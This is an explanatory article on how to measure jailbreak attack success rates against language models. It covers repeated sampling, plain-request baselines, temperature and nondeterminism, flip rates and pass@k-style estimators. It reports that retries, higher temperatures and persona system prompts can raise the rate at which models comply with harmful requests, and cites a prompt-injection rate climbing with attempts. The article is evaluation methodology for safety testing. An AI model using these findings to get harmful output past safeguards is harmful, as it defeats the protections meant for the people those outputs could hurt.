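# Measuring attack success rates with repeated sampling and a plain-request baseline

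## What an attack success rate measures, and what one response can tell

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tests in which an attack on a language model yields output that a judge labels harmful. Researchers use it to compare attacks or models, and developers use it to check whether a new safeguard helps. Measuring it requires a list of harmful requests, an attack, a model and a judge. It also requires deciding how many times to try each request, and what to count when some tries succeed and others fail. Published results often don't state these choices.

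Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get the model to answer such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks reword the request or place it in a story, and others append text to it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, applies known jailbreak techniques to prompts in eleven hazard categories, including violent crime and hate. A plain request is a harmful request sent in its original wording, with no jailbreak.

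The judge that labels the responses can be a person, a rule or another model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared three automated judges. The first was a rule that counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, given written criteria for whether a response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The three often disagreed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) assume a judge that is never wrong when they work out what different ways of counting successes measure. The same assumption is used here because it makes the arithmetic of success rates easier to follow.

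### A response is one draw

A model given the same prompt twice may refuse once and comply once, because the software that runs it normally picks each next word partly at random. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) treats the responses to a prompt as tosses of a weighted coin. Each response has a probability p of being harmful, and p stays fixed as long as the prompt, the model, its settings and the judge stay the same. For many prompts p is between 0 and 1, so the model gives a harmful response on some tries but not others.

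A tester can't observe p directly and has to estimate it from labels that mark each response as harmful or not. Some attacks also use new wording for every attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles these attacks by defining the probability over the whole chain, from the attacker's wording through the model's response to the judge's verdict.

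An ASR is therefore an estimate of an underlying probability, and two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same one. Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy to a clinical trial. If researchers compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, more data would not fix the comparison, because the two numbers estimate different things. Comparing an ASR from one try per request with an ASR from fifty tries is the same mistake.

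### Three rates from the same probabilities

The simplest summary of a list of requests, each with its own p, is the mean of p over the list. This per-response rate, which Feng and colleagues write as ASR@1, is the expected share of harmful responses if people send each request once. It applies to ordinary use only as far as the list resembles what people actually send.

A persistent attacker can discard every refusal and needs only one success. If a single response to a request is harmful with probability p, then k independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The any-of-k rate is the mean of this last probability over all requests, and it suits this kind of attacker. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a request with p = 0.01 has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, with no improvement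 to the attack. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and p is constant, which may not hold for an attack that revises its prompt after each refusal.

Papers call the any-of-k rate by several names, including ASR@k and "Top-1 of K". Many just call it the attack success rate. An ASR of 50% then means that half the requests yielded at least one harmful response, though the share of all responses that were harmful could be far smaller.

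The remaining quantity is the mean of p^k, the all-of-k rate. All k responses to a request are harmful with probability p^k, so this rate gives the share of requests on which the attack works all k times. As k grows, the rate falls towards the share of requests for which p is exactly 1. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced the measure because a system that handles refunds correctly only some of the time is of little use to a business. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip maker Qualcomm, apply it to jailbreaks because a prompt that works reliably is more dangerous than one that worked once by chance.

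The three rates are identical when k = 1, but with a larger k they differ by an amount that depends on how p varies across the requests. For example, an imaginary model A might always comply with 10 out of 100 requests and never with the other 90, while an imaginary model B complies with each of the 100 requests 10% of the time.

| Rate | Formula (mean over all requests) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
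| Per-response | p | 10% | 10% |
| Any-of-20 | 1 − (1 − p)^20 | 10% | 88% |
| All-of-20 | p^20 | 10% | practically zero |

A test with one response per request has the same expected success rate for both models, 10%, but the models need different remedies. Model A's developer has ten specific vulnerabilities to fix, and an attacker gains nothing by retrying the other 90 requests. In model B, any request can eventually succeed if the attacker keeps trying, but none succeeds reliably. Running the list a second time would begin to distinguish the models, because the same ten requests would succeed again in model A, while only about one of the hundred would succeed both times in model B.

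A and B are the extreme cases. With a per-response rate of 10% and independent attempts, no spread of p can bring the any-of-20 rate below 10% or above 88%. Real models fall in between, and their any-of-20 rate can change while the per-response rate stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this kind of change when they sampled two Llama 2 chat models 49 times on each of 100 harmful requests, under 49 different sampling configurations. The per-response rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model picks words), but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures had moved the models some way from A towards B. For many requests p fell, but for others it rose from practically zero to a small positive value, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

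The choice of rate can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues used HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, to test two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. One attack, which makes small random changes to the text of the request, did worse than the other, ADV-LLM, on a single attempt but better at 15 attempts.

### What one response per request can show

If the tester sends each request once and records 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the expected value of each entry is that request's p, so the expected value of their average is the per-response rate. The average is therefore an unbiased estimate of that rate. Any one test may come out too high or too low, but not systematically, and the error usually shrinks as the number of requests grows. One response per request is thus a legitimate design for measuring ordinary exposure.

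Broadwater and Broadwater's data show how well a few responses per request can estimate the average rate of unsafe responses. They put 5,694 requests from a safety benchmark, AIRBench, to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. With five responses to each request, 7.50% of the responses were unsafe. In a separate run with 150 responses to each, 7.54% were. A single response to each request would have given a noisier average, based on 5,694 labels instead of 28,470, but it would have varied around the same value.

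By contrast, the number of requests on which the model failed at least once rose from 771 in the short run to 1,554 in the long one. Of the 4,923 requests with no failures in five tries, 790 had at least one in the next 150. The short run measured the average well but missed about half of the requests on which the model could fail.

A single label gives very little information about the request it belongs to. With a perfect judge, a harmful response proves only that p is above 0, and a harmless one proves only that p is below 1. A request with p = 0.05 gets a harmless response 95% of the time on a single try, and five harmless responses in a row 77% of the time. A single response can also be misleading about how a model *usually* responds. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with the majority label over 20 runs at varied settings.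 The two agreed 92.5% of the time, so a test with one response would have misclassified about 7.5% of the prompts. That average includes prompts on which the model hardly varies. When p is close to one half, a single response is no better than a coin toss at showing how the model usually responds.

One response cannot show consistency either. As Monteuuis and colleagues point out, a prompt that works once in ten attempts gets the same score on a single-try test as one that works all ten times, if that try succeeds. The clearest figures on how much this can hide come from a benchmark that tests competence and involves no attacks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) set AI agents 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a single-run success rate of 46.28%. It never completed 77 of the tasks and completed 44 of them every time. On the other 386 it sometimes succeeded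 and sometimes failed, which a single run could not have shown.

A single-try rate also doesn't predict what happens under repetition, since the same 10% is compatible with model A and with model B. VentureBeat reported an example from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. The attack was a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every test case had the same p of 0.178, independent attempts would have reached about 98% by the 20th. The actual rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that the cases differed widely, with the attack succeeding on the first attempt in some and failing all 200 times in about a fifth. The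 single-attempt rate doesn't show this variation, so estimating the curve requires repeated attempts on each case.

### Why a rate needs a control

Some harmful requests succeed without any attack, so even a well-measured ASR does not show how much of the harmful output the attack caused. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that 98.76% of Claude Opus 4.1's single responses to requests that violate the company's usage policy were harmless, so a little over 1% were not. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* therefore also tests each system on unmodified prompts and reports the change in safety between the two conditions, which it calls the Resilience Gap.

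The plain-request control needs as many tries per request as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests once each to Llama 2 7B, and their Qwen3 judge labeled none of the responses harmful. They then sent each request 100 times with the same wording and settings, and the judge labeled at least one response harmful for half of the requests. An attack that scored 50% on those requests with 100 tries each would have done no better than repeating the plain requests.

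## Why the same prompt gets different answers

A model's answers to the same prompt vary for three reasons. The software that runs the model picks words partly at random, the hardware does its arithmetic slightly differently from run to run, and the provider may change the model or the system around it. A tester can control some of this variation on a self-hosted model, but much less through a commercial API.

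### Random sampling

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software divides each score by the temperature, T, and converts the results into probabilities, so that a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). It then draws one token according to these probabilities. A lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. At temperature 0, the software takes that token, which is called greedy decoding.

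Suppose only two tokens could plausibly start an answer, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. If the refusal token scores 2 points higher, the chance of complying at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(2/T)). The table shows this chance at four temperatures, along with the chance when the compliant token scores 2 points higher instead.

| Temperature | Chance of complying, refusal ahead by 2 | Chance of complying, compliance ahead by 2 |
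|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% |

Raising the temperature moves both chances towards 50%. This helps an attacker if the model usually refuses the request and hurts if it usually answers, so the average over many requests can rise, fall or stay the same. Repeated sampling magnifies the difference for the refused request. With 20 independent draws, the chance of at least one compliant opening is 30% at temperature 0.5 and 92% at temperature 1.

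Two other settings shorten the list of tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. In the example at temperature 1, the refusal token has a probability of 88.1%. With a top-p threshold of 0.85, it would be the only token left, and the model would always open with a refusal. A threshold of 0.9 would keep both tokens, so the model would still have an 11.9% chance of complying.

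The software draws tokens using a random generator that starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, it draws the same tokens. Fixing the seed makes a response repeatable, but no more typical of the model. Twenty runs with the same seed may produce 20 copies of one response, so a tester who wants to estimate p needs to use a different seed for each response and record it.

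### Why temperature zero can still vary

The same prompt often gets different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, traces the variation to the way computers add numbers.

Computers keep a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding in a different order gives slightly different scores.

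The order of addition changes with the size of the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can work through a whole sum by itself, but with a small one, the software may split a sum across several cores to keep them busy and then add up the parts. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a tester can neither see nor control. Another common explanation is that GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. He rejects this for language models because the operations they use to generate text don't normally depend on which core finishes first. When he repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

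The resulting differences are tiny, and the same token usually still scores highest. But when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can swap their order. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer can then differ too.

He measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with 1,000 greedy completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". There were 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, found that the number and version of the GPUs can also change greedy answers. The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering,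 because a rounding difference at an early token can change the rest of the chain.

Commercial models also give different answers to the same prompt, some more often than others. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

These experiments compared the text of responses, but an ASR depends on the verdict each response gets. Eighty versions of a physicist's biography would all get the label "harmless". A verdict can change only if the near-tie occurs where the model might either refuse or comply. This can happen, so p at temperature 0 is not necessarily 0 or 1, and a single greedy response isn't enough to determine which requests an attack can succeed on.

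### Serving software that removes the variation

The remedy is to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. When He replaced the relevant GPU routines with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

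Two widely used open-source programs for running models now offer batch invariance as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still labels it a beta. vLLM first supported it only on recent NVIDIA data-center chips such as the H100, and has since added older NVIDIA chips and some AMD and Intel hardware. The tested models include versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, as well as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The option may not work perfectly on all hardware. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, an engineer's blog post, describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 chips with batch invariance switched on, but passed on other hardware. A tester can check whether the option works by sending a few prompts repeatedly while the load on the server varies.

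The other program, SGLang, builds on the Thinking Machines routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. SGLang can also reproduce responses at temperatures above 0 if each request has a seed. The default seed is 42 for every request, so a tester who turned on the deterministic mode and sent a prompt 50 times without setting seeds would get the same response every time. The tester might then conclude that the attack always works or never does.

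### What commercial APIs let a tester control

OpenAI has never promised exact repeatability. Its *Advanced usage* guide offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs for requests that share a seed and all other parameters. Responses also carry a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and configuration. OpenAI expects infrastructure updates to change the fingerprint a few times a year, and warns that answers can occasionally differ even when the seed, parameters and fingerprint all match. Microsoft offers the same controls on its Azure service, also without a guarantee, and notes that a higher limit on response length generally makes answers less repeatable. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, users of OpenAI's developer forum report that the company now marks the seed as deprecated in this interface, so it may eventually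 be removed.

The option to set temperature is disappearing as well. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference warns that newer reasoning models in particular may not support every parameter. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quoted an error message saying that only the default temperature of 1 was allowed. LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to many companies' models, tells users to leave temperature unset for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, because OpenAI rejects requests that set it.

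Anthropic has also restricted sampling settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 let users set temperature or top-p, but not both. According to the third-party guide *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k causes an error in Claude Opus 4.7. The guide also says Anthropic stated that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers, ignores all three settings for Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error. A tester who asked for temperature 0 there would get ordinary sampling and could publish the results as greedy decoding.

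The tester can still control some settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and the tester also chooses the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and the limit on response length. For such models, "fixed settings" can only mean holding constant everything the interface exposes and collecting the responses within a short period. The p that the test estimates is then an average over whatever the provider varies that the tester can't see, such as server load. This average is worth estimating because an attacker using the same service faces it too, but it applies to a particular version of the service at a particular time.

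It can be hard to tell which version of a model is being tested. The full name of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's API ends in a release date, 20250929, while the default snapshot of GPT-6 Astra has no date. If a tester sends all the plain requests one week and all the attacks the next, an unnoticed change to the service in between will look like an effect of the attack. Sending both kinds of request in mixed order over the same period avoids this.

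### How much temperature changes the success rate

Researchers disagree about whether temperature matters enough to report. The clearest case that it does comes from *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, on 50 harmful requests with GPT-4 as the judge. In the model's ordinary state, an attack called LAA succeeded on one request (2%) at temperature 0 and ten (20%) at temperature 1. A second attack, PAIR, showed no clear trend, with rates between 0% and 18% throughout, so the evidence for a strong effect is limited to one attack on this one model.

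Monteuuis and colleagues tried four attacks on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They found that changing the temperature shifted attack success rates by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and concluded that papers evaluating an attack need not report the target model's temperature. It is unclear how much weight this deserves, because the paper gives its sample as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

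The two results are closer in size than they sound, since the rise from 2% to 20% is also 18 points. Whether the success rate rises or falls may depend on how high it starts. As in the two-token example, an attack that almost always fails at temperature 0 can hardly do worse at a higher temperature, and LAA started at 2%. Monteuuis and colleagues mostly re-tested prompts that had already succeeded once during a search, so those rates had plenty of room to fall. This would reconcile the findings, but neither study tested it.

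Even if the per-response rate stays flat, a higher temperature can raise the any-of-k rate, as it did in Chouldechova and colleagues' Llama 2 tests. A finding of "no systematic effect" on one rate therefore doesn't rule out an effect on the others. Such a finding is also a poor reason to leave temperature out of a paper, because attacks often come with different defaults. Park and colleagues point out that earlier work evaluated LAA at temperature 1, AutoDAN at 0.7 and PAIR at 0. A ranking based on the original figures would therefore reflect differences in temperature as well as differences between the attacks.

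The system prompt had a far larger effect than temperature in the same study. Park and colleagues kept the text of each attack fixed, set the temperature to 0 and gave seven open models system prompts describing different personalities. Telling Llama 2 7B that it was a conscientious person raised LAA's success from 2% to 58%. Telling Llama 3.1 8B that it was an agreeable person cut AutoDAN's from 54% to 2%. At least one of the five personalities raised the rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. Some of those rises were only a request or two out of 50, and trying five personalities would be expected to produce a few small rises by chance, but the large shifts are harder to explain that way. Everyday role prompts that people had shared online also produced large shifts. Across 15 of these prompts, LAA's success on Llama 2 7B ranged from 10% for an executive assistant to 86%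 for a creative writing coach. Newer models may react less strongly, but a tester can't assume so, and a rate measured with no system prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for a product that has one.

### What to fix and record

Before the first run, a tester should decide on the following and log it with the results:

- the exact model name, the provider and any gateway in between
- the full system prompt and the exact text of every request
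- temperature, top-p, top-k, reasoning effort and the limit on response length, with a note of any setting that the service rejects or ignores
- the seed of each response, where the service accepts one
- the time of each response and its system fingerprint, if there is one
- for a self-hosted model, the serving program and its version, the number format, the type and number of GPUs, and whether batch invariance was on

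It also helps to check that the settings work. If a dozen answers to an open-ended prompt vary as much at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, the service is probably not applying the temperature setting.

The main measurement should use the settings that the model's users get, including the system prompt. Greedy decoding can miss a risk that those users face. In the two-token example, it would never produce a compliant opening, even though one appears about 12% of the time at temperature 1. Greedy decoding can also miss successes in the plain-request control. Park and colleagues recorded no successes for plain requests under any system prompt, but they ran that control at temperature 0. Nguyen and colleagues sampled the same Llama 2 7B repeatedly, used a different judge, and found harmful responses.

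A greedy run is still useful as an extra check because it removes random sampling. If the same prompt gets different answers at temperature 0, the cause is the hardware, the software or a change by the provider. If a new system prompt turns dozens of refusals into compliance at temperature 0, as in Park and colleagues' tests, random sampling can't explain the difference.

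## Repeating a prompt at fixed settings

Once the settings are fixed, a tester can estimate p for each request by sending it many times and counting the harmful responses. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the exact text of the request, the model and every setting.
2. Collect m responses, each in a new conversation and, where the service accepts seeds, each with a different seed.
3. Label every response separately.
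4. For each request, record how many of the m responses got each label.

In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide, with no jailbreak, to five commercial chatbots (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). They sent each question 100 times through each chatbot's public website and 100 times through an API, and published how many of each 100 responses answered the question directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly answered one of the riskiest questions in all 100 API responses and in none of the 100 on the website, so a tester needs to fix the route (website or API) along with the other settings.

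The website runs used isolated browser sessions with memory and personalization turned off where possible, because a chatbot that can draw on earlier attempts is no longer answering the same prompt. Even separate conversations may not be fully independent. Broadwater (2026) points out in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that shared servers and rate limits can make responses resemble each other. When this happens, 100 responses contain less information than 100 independent ones, and the usual formulas overstate the precision of the result. Spreading a request's repeats over the whole test, instead of sending them back to back, reduces this risk.

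Keeping the judge's original labels, not just "pass" or "fail", is also useful because people disagree about what counts as a failure, and the labels let testers compare results under different definitions. Broadwater collected 100 responses to each of 90 requests from two small open models, Google's Gemma 3N and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Counting only harmful responses, Gemma failed about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS (5.4% against 1.3%). Adding responses that neither refused nor were labeled harmful raised the ratio to 11. Also adding gibberish, which GPT-OSS produced in 6% of its responses, lowered it to 2.5.

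### Three ways to summarize the counts

Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* is the most detailed study of how often models change their answers to the same harmful request. Larsen revised it in October 2026, and some figures differ from those in the December 2025 version. The judge in the study gives each response one of three labels: refusal, partial answer or full compliance. Larsen summarizes the labels in three ways:

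- The per-request compliance rate is the share of a request's responses that fully comply. It estimates p if only full compliance counts as harmful.
- Majority agreement is the share of a request's responses that have the most common label. Larsen calls this the Safety Stability Index. It is 1 when all the labels match and about one third when they split evenly three ways. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.
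- The flip rate is the share of requests that get at least two different labels across the repeated runs.

Suppose a model refuses a request 12 times out of 20, partly answers it 5 times and fully complies 3 times. The compliance rate is 15%, majority agreement is 60%, and the request counts as a flip.

Majority agreement and the flip rate measure consistency, not safety. A model that complies with a request every time has perfect agreement and no flips. Of the four models that Larsen tested, Gemma 3 12B had the highest average agreement, at 0.965, but refused least often, in 78.5% of responses. Qwen3 8B refused in 92.5% of responses, with a lower average agreement of 0.938.

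### How often models change their answers

Larsen tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) on 876 plain requests from HarmBench and a similar public set, AdvBench. Each model answered each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), which gave 20 responses per request from each model and 70,080 in total. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all of them.

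Over all 20 responses, the flip rate ranged from 18% for Gemma to 28% for Qwen3, with an average of 24.9%. These figures pool four temperatures, so some of the flips may come from changing the temperature. With the temperature fixed, the average flip rate across the models was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

Most of the least stable requests were for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or passages from books. The models alternated between refusing, giving part of the text with a disclaimer, and complying. A list with fewer copyright requests would probably have a lower flip rate, so these figures are a poor guide to how consistently the models refuse requests on other topics, such as weapons.

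Some flips also depend on having a separate label for partial answers. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when they were counted as refusals. Most attack tests use only two labels, harmful and harmless, so the lower figures are better for comparison with those tests.

The judge causes some flips too. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%, probably because of the rounding differences that affect greedy decoding. Identical texts should get identical labels, but the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of the 643 requests with identical Llama responses and 9 of the 154 with identical Qwen responses. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. The true number may be higher, because this check can't detect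 judging errors when the texts differ.

Larsen also recalculated the flip rate for these two models using only the responses on which Claude and a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed. The rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The filter also removes borderline responses, which may reflect real variation in the model, so the difference isn't an estimate of judge error.

Larger, newer models also change their answers. Cantor and colleagues' API test covers 55 combinations of question and model for the 11 questions that clinicians had rated as high or very high risk. In 14 of these combinations, the model answered directly in some of the 100 responses but not in others. For example, GPT-5.3 directly answered a question about whether suicide may be justified 43 times out of 100.

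A stable average can hide this kind of variation. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) collected about 322,000 responses from nine models. The flip rate reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even though the average attack success rate changed only modestly with temperature.

### Why flip rates rise with the number of runs

The flip rate rises with the number of runs, m, even if the model stays the same, because each extra run is another chance to get a different label. If each response is harmful with probability p and harmless otherwise, the chance of seeing both labels in m responses is 1 − p^m − (1 − p)^m, where the subtracted terms are the chances that all responses are harmful and that all are harmless. For a request with p = 5%, the chance of seeing both labels is 23% with 5 runs, 64% with 20 and 99% with 100.

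The average of this expression over all requests equals the any-of-m rate minus the all-of-m rate. As m grows, this average approaches the share of requests for which p is neither 0 nor 1. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without m, and two flip rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs with the same set of labels.

This affects comparisons even within Larsen's study. The average of 24.9% comes from 20 runs per request, while the 19.4% at temperature 1.0 comes from five, so part of the difference may be due to the number of runs. For the same reason, Prasad and Pal's 53.0% doesn't by itself show that their models were less consistent than Larsen's.

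In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by putting the number of runs in the name of their measure. "Total agreement rate at 10 runs", or TAR@10, is the share of questions on which all ten runs agree, or 100% minus the flip rate. They calculate it separately for the text of the response and for the answer it contains. In one multiple-choice test at temperature 0, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on 95.2% of questions, but there was no question on which it gave the same text all ten times. In an attack test, the judge's label takes the place of the answer.

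A tester who has kept the counts can convert a flip rate to a smaller number of runs. Suppose 1 of 20 responses to a request was harmful. Five responses drawn at random from the 20 would include the harmful one 25% of the time, so the request counts as 0.25 of a flip. Averaging these values over all requests gives a flip rate comparable with one from a five-run test. Converting to a larger number of runs is harder because it requires assumptions about how p varies between requests.

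### What a majority label misses

Larsen also examined how many responses a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses for 92.5% of requests. The majority label of three responses matched it for 95.1%, and that of ten responses for 97.8%. Larsen therefore recommends at least three responses per request.

These percentages somewhat overstate how reliable small samples are. The smaller samples come from the same 20 responses as the majority they are compared with, so a sample of ten already contains half of the responses that determine that majority. Agreement is also automatic for the roughly 70% of requests on which all 20 labels matched. On the rest, a single response disagreed with the majority about a quarter of the time. Agreement also depends on temperature. In a separate comparison, a single response matched the majority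 of five responses on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

More seriously, the majority label is the wrong target for most safety tests. If a model complies with a request once in 20 tries, the majority label is "refusal" and the request counts as safe. It would still count as safe if the model complied nine times. Three responses may be enough to find a model's usual answer but still miss the risk, as the table shows for requests with different values of p.

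| p | All 3 responses harmless | Majority of 3 harmless | At least one harmful response in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 5% | 86% | 99% | 64% |
| 20% | 51% | 90% | 99% |
| 40% | 22% | 65% | over 99.9% |

If each response has a p = 5% chance of being harmful, all three responses in a sample will be harmless 86% of the time. Taking a majority vote misses the harmful behavior even more often, because a sample with one harmful response and two harmless ones is counted as harmless. As long as p is below one half, sampling more responses makes a harmless majority more likely, even though an attacker who keeps trying also becomes more likely to succeed.

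Cantor and colleagues' data include examples of such low rates. Their six riskiest questions, five chatbots and two routes make 60 combinations, each with 100 responses. In 44 combinations, none of the responses was direct, and in another five, between one and six were direct. For each of those five, a test with three responses would have had an 83% to 97% chance of missing the direct answers, and the majority label would have been "not direct".

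A direct answer isn't necessarily harmful, although clinicians had judged that answering these questions carried a very high risk. The automated judge's labels differed from those of human raters on 3.7% of a sample of 300 responses, so a few of the direct answers could be labeling errors. But it labeled none of the 4,400 responses in the other 44 combinations as direct, which suggests that it rarely labels a plain refusal as a direct answer.

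A majority label describes what someone who asks once will most likely see. It also suits a product that generates several responses and acts on the majority decision, a safeguard that Larsen recommends for high-stakes uses. In a test of what an attacker can obtain by retrying, the count for each request is far more informative.

The number of responses needed per request depends on what the tester wants to know. Broadwater found that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 responses per request, but those estimates are averages over many requests, which settle much sooner than the estimate for any single request. If a request has a 5% chance of producing a harmful response on each try, it will produce none in 20 tries 36% of the time, and none in 50 tries 8% of the time.

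Even 100 harmless responses don't show that p is 0, since a request with p = 1% produces that result 37% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any maximum number of roughly independent trials, a rate of harm can be so low that finding no harmful responses isn't informative evidence of safety, no matter how varied the prompts are.

Looking only at requests that have already succeeded creates the opposite error. Larsen estimated how many times someone would need to send a request before the model fully complied, and reported a median of two. That median covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of request and model in which at least one of the 20 responses fully complied. In the other 87%, the model never fully complied, so the median does not mean that almost any request will succeed by the second try. About 9% of all combinations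 (69% of the 454) had an expected wait of five tries or fewer.

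## Estimating success within many attempts

A tester can use the number of harmful responses to each request to estimate the any-of-k rate, the share of requests that yield at least one harmful response in k attempts. If k is no larger than the number of responses collected per request, the tester can calculate the estimate with one short formula. For a larger k, the tester has to forecast the rate, and the result depends mostly on the requests that rarely or never succeeded in the test.

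### Up to the number of responses collected

Suppose a tester has n = 20 responses to a request, c = 2 of them harmful, and wants the chance of at least one success in k = 10 attempts. Looking only at the first ten responses would waste half the data and make the result depend on their order. It is better to consider every possible set of ten responses and work out what share of the sets contain a harmful one. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k responses from n, and C(n − c, k) ways to choose only harmless ones, so the share is

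1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

In the example this is 76%. If fewer than k responses are harmless, every set of k includes a harmful one, so the estimate is 100%. The tester calculates the estimate for each request and averages the results.

This estimator is unbiased. The responses in any one set of k are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^k, just as they would be in k new attempts. Averaging over all the overlapping sets reduces the noise without changing the expected value.

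The formula comes from tests of programming ability. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to evaluate Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. It estimates what they called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes a set of tests. They generated 200 programs per problem to estimate it for k up to 100. Attack tests use the same formula but count harmful responses instead of correct programs.

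Calculating C(n, k) directly produces very large numbers. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, gives code that avoids them by using an equivalent formula, which multiplies together 1 − k/i for every i from n − c + 1 to n and subtracts the result from 1. In the example, (1 − 10/19) × (1 − 10/20) is about 0.24, so the estimate is again 76%.

Putting c/n in place of p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose a request has p = 10%, so the true chance of success within ten attempts is 65%, and the tester collects ten responses. About 35% of the time, none will be harmful and the estimate will be zero. The average estimate across all possible outcomes is 49%. The estimate is too low because the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. Chen and colleagues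 found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. It does shrink as n grows, so an attack can seem stronger just because someone tested it with more responses.

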